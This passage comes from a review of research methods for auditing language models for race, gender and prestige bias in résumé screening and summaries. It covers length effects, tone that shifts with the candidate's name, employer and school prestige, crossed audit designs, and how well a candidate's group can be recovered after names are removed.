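The evidence on length is less consistent. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, an analysis of 6.7 million Chinese résumés, found that women wrote less, unlike the LinkedIn study by Altenburger and colleagues, though with longer sentences and more varied vocabulary. The résumés came from a far broader population than the LinkedIn study's matched business-school graduates, so differences in careers could explain some of the disagreement.

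Writing differently from men also does not necessarily cost women money. *The Resume Paradox* (2023), based on millions of US résumés, found that the gender pay gap was smaller in occupations where men's and women's language differed more. These language differences corresponded to 11 percent of the variation in the pay gap across occupations.

### Does a shorter résumé increase the gap?

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models for bias on full résumés, then repeated the tests on résumés that contained only a name and a job title. They used three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers to measure how similar the texts are. For the full-résumé tests, they added names to more than 500 real résumés, selected the 10 percent most similar to each job description, and checked whether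 the selection favoured one group. They ran one gender test and one race test for each combination of model and occupation, making 27 of each.

| Share of tests with this result | Full résumé | Name and job title only |
|---|---|---|
| Significant gender gap | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| Significant racial gap | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| White names favoured | 85.1% | 62.9% |
| Black names favoured | 8.6% | 33.3% |

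Wilson and Caliskan conclude that shorter résumés lead to more bias. Both the number of significant gaps and the differences in selection rates rose when the résumés were shortened. But the entire increase in significant gender gaps came from tests that favoured women, and Black names did better much more often than before. An auditor who averaged the results of all the tests could have concluded that shortening the résumés reduced the bias against Black candidates.

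The comparison also changes the name's share of the text, as well as the length. That share is much larger when the text contains only a name and a job title, so the name naturally has more influence on the numbers that represent the text. No employer would choose between candidates on so little information. The three models are also old, and they measure similarity rather than follow instructions to judge a candidate.

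In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used résumé length to investigate why a model favours one gender. Economists distinguish two explanations for employer discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, the employer simply prefers one group. In statistical discrimination, the employer lacks information about a candidate and uses group membership to guess at it. For example, more women than men in the European Union have degrees, so a model might infer that a woman is better educated. This inference should matter less once the résumé lists the candidate's education, while a fixed preference should remain.

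The researchers took 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and removed names and other signs of gender. They made three versions of each, labelled male, female or without a gender. They used labels because names can convey more than gender. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé, with 1 as the best rank. They repeated this with shortened résumés, made by randomly selecting about 10, 40 or 60 percent of the passages. They then estimated

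Dᵢₜ = αᵢ + β × log(Iᵢₜ) + error

where Dᵢₜ is the male version's rank minus the female version's rank for résumé i at length t, and Iᵢₜ is the number of words. A positive D means that the model ranked the man lower. If β is zero, the gap doesn't change with length, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of a fixed preference. If β differs from zero, they interpret the change as statistical discrimination.

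All ten models ranked women higher on average, and seven had a significant gap in at least one industry. The gap changed significantly with length in only two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. To check that the method could detect guessing, the researchers replaced gender with other facts, such as whether the candidate lived nearby. With these facts, the gap for GPT-4o clearly depended on length.

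The results for Claude 3 Sonnet fit the guessing explanation. If the logarithms are natural, β = −0.066 and an average α of 0.553 predict that the preference for women falls from 0.25 ranks for a 100-word résumé to 0.10 ranks for a 1,000-word one.

The sign of α cannot show which gender Llama 3 8B inherently prefers. Wang and colleagues report β = 0.0383 and α = −0.165 for this model, and take the negative α as evidence of a fixed preference for men. However, α is the predicted gap when log(I) is zero, which means a résumé of one word. The formula predicts a gap of 0.01 ranks at 100 words and 0.10 at 1,000 words, both in favour of women. Measuring length in hundreds of words would change α to about +0.01 without changing any prediction.

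A constant gap is also weaker evidence of a fixed preference than it may seem. Because they ran about 100 tests, Wang and colleagues counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0005. This threshold reduces false positives, but it could miss a moderate effect of length. A model may also use gender to guess at something résumés rarely mention, such as how well someone works in a team. Adding more of the usual résumé text would not replace that guess, so the gap would stay constant even though the model was discriminating statistically.

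*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites the JobFair result as a sign that gender affects evaluations independently of qualifications. But JobFair tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the evidence on newer models is mostly about a different question. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), for example, found almost no correlation between résumé length and success when models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared résumés directly. This suggests that length barely affects which résumé wins, but the gap between two names on the same résumé could still depend on its length.

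### When the name changes the tone

In these experiments, the tone of the profile was fixed before the model received a name. In some hiring systems, one model first summarises the résumé for a recruiter or another model, and the name can influence the wording of that summary.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied this with 1,073 artificial résumés covering 232 job titles. They took the job descriptions from a US government database and gave every job four tasks of different kinds to make the résumés comparable. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and with three real job postings. GPT-4o-mini and three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 9B and Qwen2.5 32B) summarised each pairing of named résumé and job posting twice. They produced 982,656 summaries, and 928,568 remained after the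 researchers removed incomplete sets and wrongly formatted summaries.

Each summary had to be four sentences long. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the candidate suited the job. The models also had to avoid gendered pronouns, and 99.6 percent of the summaries left out the candidate's first name.

The name made almost no difference to length or sentiment, the usual measures. Summaries averaged between 85 and 119 tokens, depending on the model, and the largest difference between any two groups was 0.71 tokens. The largest difference in VADER sentiment scores was about 0.01. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but only because the sample was so large. The facts were also fairly stable. A fact-checking model generally rated the first three sentences as supported by the résumé, although its confidence varied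 more between names for the third sentence than for the first.

The fourth sentence varied in ways that length and sentiment did not reveal. The researchers used a classifier to estimate its agency, meaning how strongly it presents the candidate as someone who takes initiative. Llama's summary of one résumé for a chief executive job mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. The classifier gave the first version 0.08 for agency and the second 0.90. Both versions are favourable, so their sentiment scores would hardly differ.

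To allow for chance, the researchers measured how much agency differed between repeated runs with the same name and set a threshold that only 5 percent of these differences exceeded. Differences between names exceeded the threshold noticeably more often than differences between repeated runs in the three open models, but only about as often in GPT-4o-mini. The average differences between groups were small, so the large differences did not consistently favour one group.

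To test whether the wording affected decisions, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate candidates' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for summaries that Gemma wrote. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest ratings that a résumé received under its eight names.

| Judge | Text it read | Average spread | Spread of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
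| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence only | 0.74 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence only | 0.71 | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% |

When the judges read the résumés directly, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentence, this pattern almost disappeared, but each candidate's ratings varied more between names. Adding the three factual sentences reduced this spread to about the level for résumés. It helped less in the tenth of cases where agency had varied most between names. In those cases, 15.2 percent of the full summaries still had a spread of at least 2 points, compared with 7.2 percent when the judges read the same candidates' résumés.

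Of the cases with an unusually large difference between names, 72 to 88 percent also had an unusually large difference between two runs under the same name. Most of these candidates' summaries were therefore unstable even when the name stayed the same, so not all of this variation can be attributed to race or gender. Longer résumés were generally less likely to show a large change between names, while résumés with more jobs were more likely to show one.

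These results show that controlling for tone can remove part of the effect an audit is meant to measure. For example, changing the name on a résumé might lower a candidate's final rating by 2 points, 1.5 of them because the summary now sounds less assertive. An auditor who compared only summaries with equal agency would find a gap of just 0.5 points, even though the name caused the full 2-point drop. In *Bias in the Tails*, such changes in the summaries went in both directions, so controlling for them would hardly affect the average gap but would hide how differently the system treats individual candidates. If the changes consistently favoured one group, the average would be wrong too. Controlling for the VADER score would do little harm here, but only because the score barely reflects the change.

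Auditors can safely hold a biography's tone fixed if the biography existed before they inserted the name, because the name cannot have affected it. If the model writes a summary after reading the name, the summary's tone is part of the system's response, and an auditor who wants to measure the name's full effect should not control for it.

### Ways to equalise length and tone

The most obvious way to control for length is to select biographies with equal word counts, but this can change who is in the sample. If women average 150 words and men 200, a sample in which everyone wrote 175 contains women who wrote more than average for women and men who wrote less than average for men. These people may also be atypical of their gender in seniority or confidence. Editing the biographies to the same length keeps the original people but changes the information about them, because cutting may remove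 a qualification and padding adds words the candidate never wrote.

Truncation, which keeps only the first part of a text, is easy to automate. Wilson and Caliskan cut their full résumés after 1,300 tokens to save computing time. Since most résumés begin with the latest job, truncation usually removes early jobs and sometimes education, and people with long careers lose the most. Selecting passages at random, as in JobFair, does not favour the latest job, but it still removes qualifications.

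Rewriting every biography in the same tone preserves more of the facts, at least in principle. But tone and fact often overlap. Changing "led the project" to "worked on the project" makes a sentence less assertive, but it also gives the candidate a smaller role. A common tone also removes real information if, for example, careless writing is relevant to the job. And if communal wording counts against women only, as in the experiment by Madera and colleagues, rewriting hides that penalty.

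A researcher can generate several versions of each text that keep the facts and vary the style, instead of choosing one tone. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, did this to find out why US school students from better-off families get higher marks for their essays. They used 20,759 essays with marks from 1 to 6. Better-off students scored 0.67 points higher on average and wrote longer essays, with an average of 451 words compared with 368. GPT-4o rewrote every essay at six levels of writing quality, with instructions to keep the content and meaning the same. It also produced six versions without any instructions about style.

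The method assumes that a mark is the sum of a part for content and a part for style. If all essays go through the same set of rewrites, the style part becomes the same on average for both groups, and any remaining gap must come from content. The gap due to style is what the rewriting removed. The same calculation would work for biographies:

| | Score of the original | Average score of the rewrites |
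|---|---|---|
| Man's biography | 70 | 71 |
| Woman's biography | 66 | 69 |

The original gap is 4 points. The gap between the rewrites is 71 − 69 = 2 points, which the method attributes to content. Rewriting adds 1 point to the man's score and 3 to the woman's, so the other 2 points come from style. For the essays, Kunievsky and Pertusi attributed 69 percent of the gap (about 0.46 points) to content, 26 percent (about 0.17 points) to style and 5 percent (about 0.03 points) to differences in how the two groups' essays were marked.

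The split is accurate only if the rewrites preserve the original content. Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o compare each rewrite with the original and discarded those it judged to have changed the content, between 0.19 and 3.96 percent depending on the style. But a model may overlook the kinds of changes it tends to make itself. In an example from the paper, a student mentions the argument that teachers should design summer projects so that students can learn over the summer. The most polished rewrite turns this into "a structured opportunity for summer learning", which adds an idea the student did not express. A similar rewrite of a résumé could turn a routine duty into an achievement.

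The method also requires rewriting to have the same effect on both groups' texts when their content is equal. Kunievsky and Pertusi propose checking whether moving from one style to another changes the score by the same amount in both groups. This check would not detect an error common to all styles. If GPT-4o strengthened poorer students' arguments by the same amount in every rewrite, the rewrites would pass the check, but the method would underestimate the gap in content and overestimate the gap in style.

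Another weakness is that no person marked the rewritten essays. The researchers predicted the marks with a statistical model trained on the students' own essays, and this model may be less accurate on text by GPT-4o. The part of the model that represented content read only the first 512 tokens of an essay, which is usually slightly fewer than 512 words. This limit probably cut more from the essays of better-off students. Auditors of a hiring model can avoid both problems by asking the model to score every rewritten biography in full.

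More specific instructions can also make the rewrites easier to check. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests language models that review scientific papers, varied how proficient and how confident the writing sounded. The researchers based the changes on features documented by linguists, such as range of vocabulary, rather than simply asking a model to imitate a type of author. They then checked separately that the rewrites preserved the content and had the intended style.

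In a hiring audit, the auditor should rewrite each biography before adding names, as was done with the neutralised biographies. The auditor can then swap the names on every version and calculate a separate gap for each style. If a communal version produced a gap and an agentic version of the same career did not, the auditor would know that the model rates women lower than men for the same communal wording, which a single neutral version could not show.

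## Named employers, schools and prestige

A rewriting model can change the tone of a biography without changing its facts. But an employer's name is itself a fact about the candidate, so an auditor who changes or removes it also changes the information given to the model being tested.

A hiring prompt can name the company that is hiring, which is the same for every candidate, and the companies where the candidate has worked. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the posting named the hiring company and both candidates in a pair had identical employment histories, so neither kind of employer name could create a gap between the two versions, but either could change the size of one. Without a name swap, candidates for the same job share the hiring company but differ in their past employers, so only past employers can be confounders, mediators or proxies.

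### What a past employer conveys

Three years as an engineer at Google is evidence of a candidate's skill, because Google presumably tested her before hiring her and she has since worked on large systems. The job also carries prestige, which may impress a reader who knows nothing about what she did there. And it gives clues to her background, since large technology companies hire more men than women as engineers, have offices in particular cities and recruit heavily from certain universities.

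Language models have learned some of these associations. *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024) had older models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, invent professionals at Google, Meta and Microsoft. The models gave these people degrees from universities such as Stanford and Harvard too often, whether the job was junior or senior. A famous employer on a résumé may therefore lead a model to associate the candidate with an elite education, even if the résumé doesn't mention one.

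A prestigious employer on a profile can also indicate social class. *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019) studied firms that recruit at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Wharton's summary of the same name, employers valued a summer internship as much as an extra 0.21 grade points. They rated a summer job taken for the money, such as waiting tables, statistically no higher than a summer without work. Students who cannot afford an unpaid internship may therefore lack the employer names that recruiters reward.

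Deleting the employers' names would not remove every such clue. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), simple classifiers could still infer gender fairly well after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed.

### Adding the hiring company to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that look unbiased in a simple audit still do when the prompt describes a real company. They used just over 100 real résumés from information technology and varied the name and pronouns on each to indicate a Black or white woman or man. The models answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

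The simple version followed earlier audits. The realistic version added that Meta was hiring for mid-level roles in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, and included a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the average over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model offered more interviews under Black names.

| Model | Racial gap, simple (points) | Racial gap, Meta (points) | Interview rate, simple | Interview rate, Meta |
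|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 12 percent comes from the largest of these gaps. The gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women, reaching 6.8 points in Mistral. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple test, and by 6.1 points with the Meta description.

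The interview rates suggest that the gap grew partly because the models became stricter. In the simple test they accepted most candidates under any name, which left little room for a gap. With the Meta description they accepted fewer, so more candidates were close to the cut-off, where a small bonus can change the answer. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution and a Black name adds the same small amount to each score in both tests, the stricter cut-off alone would have raised the gap from 1.1 to about 1.7 points in Claude 4 Sonnet and from 1.9 to about 3.5 in Mistral. The observed gaps were 8.9 and 11.6, so the added text seems to have increased the name's influence as well as making that influence easier to detect.

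It is less clear which part of the text caused the gaps. Karvonen and Marks suspected Meta's statements about diversity, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those statements. They found bias in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and of Palantir, for a job in Texas. But each description combined a company name with a culture statement, and sometimes with a location, so the experiment doesn't show whether the name itself caused the gap. An invented company with an equally long description would be a useful comparison. The prompts also lacked detailed job requirements, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, and a model with no clear criteria may rely more on other cues.

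Telling the models to be selective widened the racial gap, separately from any effect of the Meta description. When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap with the Meta description alone fell to under 3 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost to zero in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Karvonen and Marks then added that the company could interview only about the top 10 percent of applicants, the gap rose to nearly 8 points in Claude and about 7 in Gemini, but only from just under 4 to 4.6 in GPT-4o.

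The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet read a résumé from a military IT specialist who had applied to Meta. It recommended an interview when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, noting that all the experience was in government but judging the skills transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because he lacked experience at modern technology companies. Naming Meta gave the model a reason to consider past employers, and it weighed the same employer differently for the two candidates. This is a single selected example, so it cannot show how often this happens.

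A later study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), used the same collection of résumés and found smaller gaps in the same direction. Its automated system proposes features that might affect a decision, adds them to or removes them from each résumé, and keeps those that change the model's answers but do not appear in its stated reasons. Across seven models, the race and gender effects it kept ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 points, and all favoured Black or female candidates. Most came from models released in 2025. No racial effect passed both tests in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemma 3 27B. The method leaves out effects that are too small to detect or that a model openly mentions, so it cannot give an average for all models.

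### Replacing names with colleges

In a second experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line to each résumé listing active membership of a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, to suggest a Black candidate, and Georgetown University or Emory University to suggest a white candidate. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, DC, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, so the comparison holds the city roughly constant.

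All four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested offered more interviews to candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, than to candidates from Georgetown and Emory. But they mention that a college also conveys prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse is a men's college, so replacing Emory with Morehouse changes the likely gender too. Ordinary prestige probably doesn't explain the preference, because Georgetown and Emory rank higher in most national league tables. If the models favored higher-ranked colleges, the gap would understate their preference for Black candidates. The gap could still reflect something else about Howard and Morehouse, such as the achievement of succeeding at a less wealthy institution.

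Karvonen and Marks tried to isolate race by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that goes with race. They took these texts from a separate set of artificial scenarios, so the direction did not come from the college résumés. They then replaced each activation v with

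v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the race direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 6 for Black people and 2 for white people, b is 4. The edit moves every activation to 4 along this direction and leaves the rest of v alone. They made the same change for gender, at every layer of the model.

The table gives the preference for the historically Black colleges, in percentage points, before and after the edit.

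| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The gap depended at least partly on the model's representation of race, since editing that representation removed it. The evidence is clearest for Mistral, whose interview rate fell from 62 to 51 percent for Howard and Morehouse but only from 54 to 52 percent for Georgetown and Emory. The edit therefore removed an advantage held mainly by the historically Black colleges and otherwise changed the decisions little.

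The result for Gemma-3 12B is harder to interpret. The edit raised the model's interview rate from 50 to 70 percent for candidates from Georgetown and Emory, and from 58 to 68 percent for candidates from Howard and Morehouse. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 3.7 points. Because its effects were so broad, the edit may have narrowed the gap partly by changing how the model judges candidates in general.

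Even in Mistral, the race direction may contain more than race. Names that suggest race also suggest class, and the model may represent Black colleges, Black names and ideas about disadvantage in similar ways. Removing what they share would remove all of these influences. Editing a direction for institutional prestige, or a random one, for comparison would show whether the effect is specific to race. The experiment makes it likely that race was part of the cause, but it cannot show that the models treated the college only as a sign of race.

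### Does prestige matter when the work is the same?

A peer reviewer can read the work itself, so they should have less need to guess its quality from the author's institution. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used peer review to test prestige separately from content. They took ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS*, removed the authors' names, and disguised the titles and abstracts so that GPT-4o-mini no longer recognised the papers. They attributed each paper to Harvard, Stanford, or a much less prestigious public university in the same state as one of those two. They combined every institution with 40 names and repeated each combination 50 times.

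The model's quality scores were 1.0 percent lower for the less prestigious institutions when it acted as an editor and 0.6 percent lower when it acted as a reviewer. Reviewers' recommendations to reject rose by about half a percentage point, from a base of 6.7 percent. The overall effects of the author's race and gender on the scores were at most 0.3 percent. Prestige and gender also interacted. The penalty for women relative to men was 0.6 percent larger in reviewers' scores at the less prestigious institutions than at Harvard and Stanford, and 1.6 percentage points larger in recommendations to reject. An audit using only one kind of institution would have missed this difference.

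Reviewers cannot check everything in a paper, so they may treat the institution as a sign of whether the data are reliable. Howell and colleagues therefore go a little too far in arguing that, when papers are identical, affiliation gives no information about the work and is purely a mark of status. A hiring model must infer even more than a reviewer, because a résumé only summarises a candidate's work. Giving some weight to a demanding employer can thus be reasonable in hiring, but it is unfair if the weight depends on the candidate's race or gender.

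Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, tested how a candidate's school affects models' ratings in a hiring task. They took 400 pairs of real job descriptions and résumés from 40 occupation groups and varied the names and schools to get 32,000 combinations. The schools were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Twelve models, the newest from 2024, rated each match from 1 to 10. GPT-4o showed no clear gender or racial bias from names, and overall, schools affected ratings more often than names did. Llama 3.1 was sensitive to the school in 40 percent of the occupations, compared with 20 percent for the previous version.

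These percentages show how often an effect appeared, not how large it was. Iso and colleagues used a regression that sets weak effects to zero and counted any effect that remained. In Llama 3.1, the average differences between the Ivy League and either historically Black or women's colleges were at most about 0.03 points. The comparison also mixes prestige with race or gender, since an Ivy League university differs from a historically Black college in both prestige and racial makeup.

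Prestige is just as hard to separate from region. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) separates them by using a more and a less prestigious university from each region: MIT and Framingham State University in the United States, and Mexico's national university and Ecuador's University of Guayaquil in Latin America. For research jobs, four models gave a bonus of 0.16 points out of 10 for prestige and 0.19 for a US institution. Comparing only MIT with Guayaquil would not have separated the two effects.

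Having a degree at all can affect a model's rating of an applicant more than race or gender does. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate invented applicants for an operations manager job from 0 to 100. All applicants had eight years of relevant experience, had managed 15 people and met every listed requirement. They covered every combination of race, gender, age group, type of citizenship and whether they had an undergraduate degree, all of which the prompt stated. A degree added 2.13 points, being Black rather than white added 1.14, and being a woman added 0.37.

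White men without degrees had the lowest average rating, 92.71, and Black women with degrees had the highest, 3.66 points above it. The separate effects of race, gender and having a degree add up to 3.64 points, so on average there was almost no additional effect from combining them. One in seven ratings was the maximum of 100, which could have hidden larger differences. The prompt named no university or employer, so the study measured the effect of having a degree but not of the degree's prestige.

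### Few direct tests of past employers

Published audits of language models rarely randomise the employers in a candidate's history. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested company prestige in legal cases. It varied only whether a company was ordinary or prestigious, and compared the compensation that the models awarded. This comparison does not show whether a model would give a former employee of the prestigious company a better hiring score.

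The closest evidence comes from a study of human employers. Kessler and colleagues gave each employer 40 hypothetical résumés with randomly chosen names, grades and internships. Employers had a reason to answer honestly because they would receive résumés of real students who matched their ratings. On average, they were as interested in women and minority candidates as in white men, but they gave white men more credit for a prestigious internship. Low, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that women and minorities got only about half the boost that white men did.

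An audit of human employers found a different pattern. S. Michael Gaddis sent them applications from Black and white candidates with degrees from elite or less selective universities. Penn Today reports that white candidates with elite degrees got one response for every six résumés (about 17 percent), and Black candidates one for every eight (12.5 percent). Black candidates from less selective universities had a response rate below 7 percent, according to Inside Higher Ed. The University Record's *‘Elite’ degrees give African Americans little advantage in job market* reports that Black graduates of elite universities did only as well as white graduates of less selective ones. By these rounded figures, an elite degree helped both groups by similar amounts, raising the response rate by 4 or 5 points for white candidates and by at least 5 for Black candidates. The racial gap remained at both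 levels of selectivity.

So a prestigious name may help one group less than the other, as with the internships, or help both about equally, as with the degrees. We can't infer from either result how current language models treat past employers, especially since many models favour the groups that did worse in these human studies.

### Masking, describing, matching or crossing

The simplest way for an auditor to handle past employers is to mask them, replacing each employer's name with a placeholder such as "Company A". Gaebler and colleagues treated colleges similarly. Masking avoids contradictions with the candidate's inserted name and keeps differences in prestige out of the comparison. But it removes evidence of skill and makes the profile less like the ones employers receive.

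A description such as "a regional bank with 400 employees" restores some of that evidence. The auditor has to word it carefully, because "a leading global bank" still conveys prestige and "a women's health charity" still hints at gender. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) proposes a stricter version for decisions in general, in which a language model fills in a form with fixed fields and an ordinary program then scores the form by a written rule. In hiring, the fields might be years of experience and team size. The model could still fill in a field differently for different names, so the auditor would also have to test whether swapping names changes the forms.

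Matching keeps employers' real names and pairs employers of similar prestige. This is useful when the employers themselves signal the group, as Howard and Georgetown did, but it is hard to find employers that the model rates as equally prestigious. The measure of prestige has to come from a separate source, such as a survey of recruiters, because the model's own scores can hide the effect of race. For example, an auditor might pair employers that get equal scores on profiles without candidate names. If the model gives Howard 3 fewer points for prestige and 3 more because it infers that the candidate is Black, Howard and Georgetown will get the same score. The auditor would accept them as a match, and the effect of race would disappear from the results.

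Crossing means showing every employer with every name on the same base profile. It is the only one of these designs that shows whether an employer is worth more to one group than to another. Suppose an auditor tests a famous and an unknown software company and gets the following invented scores:

| | Famous employer | Unknown employer | Employer masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A names | 80 | 70 | 71 |
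| Group B names | 74 | 69 | 70 |
| Gap | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The famous employer adds 10 points under group A names but only 5 under group B names. This 5-point difference equals the difference between the gaps, 6 − 1. Statisticians call it an interaction, and a regression can estimate it for many employers at once.

The masked test finds a gap of 1 point and misses the 6-point gap among people from the famous company. With a shortlist cut-off of 75, the model would accept a candidate from that company under a group A name and reject the same candidate under a group B name. In the masked test it would reject both, so the auditor would see no difference in the decisions. The masked result applies to the employer's system only if the employer also masks résumés before its model reads them.

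A single average from the crossed test could also mislead, because it depends on how many profiles name the famous company. It would be 3.5 points if half of them did, but 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 points if one in five did. The auditor should report the gap for each type of employer, as well as an average that reflects the real mix of applicants.

In a crossed design, an auditor needs four times as many profiles to measure the interaction (the difference between the two gaps) as precisely as the average gap, assuming the four average scores have independent errors with equal variance. If that variance is s², the average gap has a variance of s² and the interaction has a variance of 4s². Using the same base profiles in all four cells reduces both errors, and a language model can process tens of thousands of versions cheaply. Keeping the profiles believable is harder, because a job title or project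 that makes sense at Google may look odd at a ten-person firm.

A ceiling effect can also produce an interaction. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found that a publication in *Nature*, rather than in an obscure journal, added 2.13 points for candidates from Guayaquil and 1.75 for those from MIT. The models may have given the achievement more weight when the university was less famous, but the researchers note that MIT candidates already scored close to 8 and may have had less room to rise. Testing the same employers on weaker base profiles would help distinguish these explanations.

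Crossing gives both groups the same employers, but real groups of applicants differ in where they have worked. In the invented example, suppose that 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have worked for the famous company, and the rest for the unknown one. The group averages are then 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73 and 0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 69 = 69.5, a gap of 3.5 points. If group B had the same employers as group A, its average would be 0.3 × 74 + 0.7 × 69 = 70.5, and the gap would be 2.5 points. The remaining 1 point comes from the difference in how many people in each group got to work at the famous company, and swapping names on a résumé cannot measure it.

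## What still reveals the group when names are removed

An employer can try to prevent bias by deleting names from résumés before a model reads them, but the rest of the text may still reveal a candidate's group, as the colleges did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. *Recoverability* is how accurately a model or classifier can infer a candidate's group from a profile without a name.

### Testing recoverability

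The auditor starts with profiles whose group they already know, because the applicants reported it or the auditor wrote the profiles to suggest it. They delete names, pronouns and other direct statements of the group, then have a program guess the group from the remaining text. The program can be a classifier trained on other profiles labelled by group, or a language model asked to name the group.

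A trained classifier measures how much information about the group the text contains, at least in a form the classifier can use. A language model's answers show what that model can infer about the group when asked. Neither shows that a model infers the group on its own while screening candidates.

The auditor then compares the result with chance. Random guesses would be right half the time for two groups of equal size, and a quarter of the time for four. But if 80 percent of the applicants are men, a program can be right 80 percent of the time by always answering "man".

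Finally, the auditor removes one kind of content at a time, such as hobbies, and repeats the test. A large fall in accuracy shows that the program relied on that content, but a small fall is harder to interpret because the program may have used another clue instead. If a résumé lists both Mandarin and a Chinese chess club, deleting only one may leave accuracy unchanged.

Accuracy can hide poor performance on one group, so many researchers report the F1 score instead. Suppose a model reads 50 women's and 50 men's résumés. It labels 40 of them as women's and is right about 30. Its precision for women, the share of its "woman" labels that are right, is 30/40 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the women it finds, is 30/50 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

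F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

For men, precision is 40/60 = 0.67 and recall is 40/50 = 0.80, so F1 is 0.73. The macro-F1 is the average F1 over the groups, here 0.70. A perfect model scores 1. A model that labels everyone a woman has an F1 of 0.67 for women and 0 for men, so its macro-F1 is 0.33. With four groups of equal size, a model that gives everyone the same label has a macro-F1 of 0.10.

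### Gender in real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc ran this test in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, using 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. The applicants had reported their own gender. Men and women often do different jobs, which would make gender easy to guess, so the researchers paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills, the same degree level and field, and about the same amount of experience.

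The table shows how well the classifiers told men's résumés from women's as the researchers removed more content. The score is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's résumé. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Content removed | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
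| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same content | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.54 |

Removing hobbies made almost no difference. Switching to BigBird, a neural network that processes words in context, raised the score from 0.75 to 0.82 on the same text. A low score may therefore mean only that the classifier was weak, and today's language models are far more capable than BigBird.

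Some of the most predictive words were personal, such as "ballet" and "scout", but others described work, such as "receptionist" and "forklift". Deleting words like these also removes information that an employer needs. To measure this loss, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants had received a callback. Its accuracy began to fall only after the gender score had dropped to about 0.7, but the model was useless by the time gender was almost unrecoverable.

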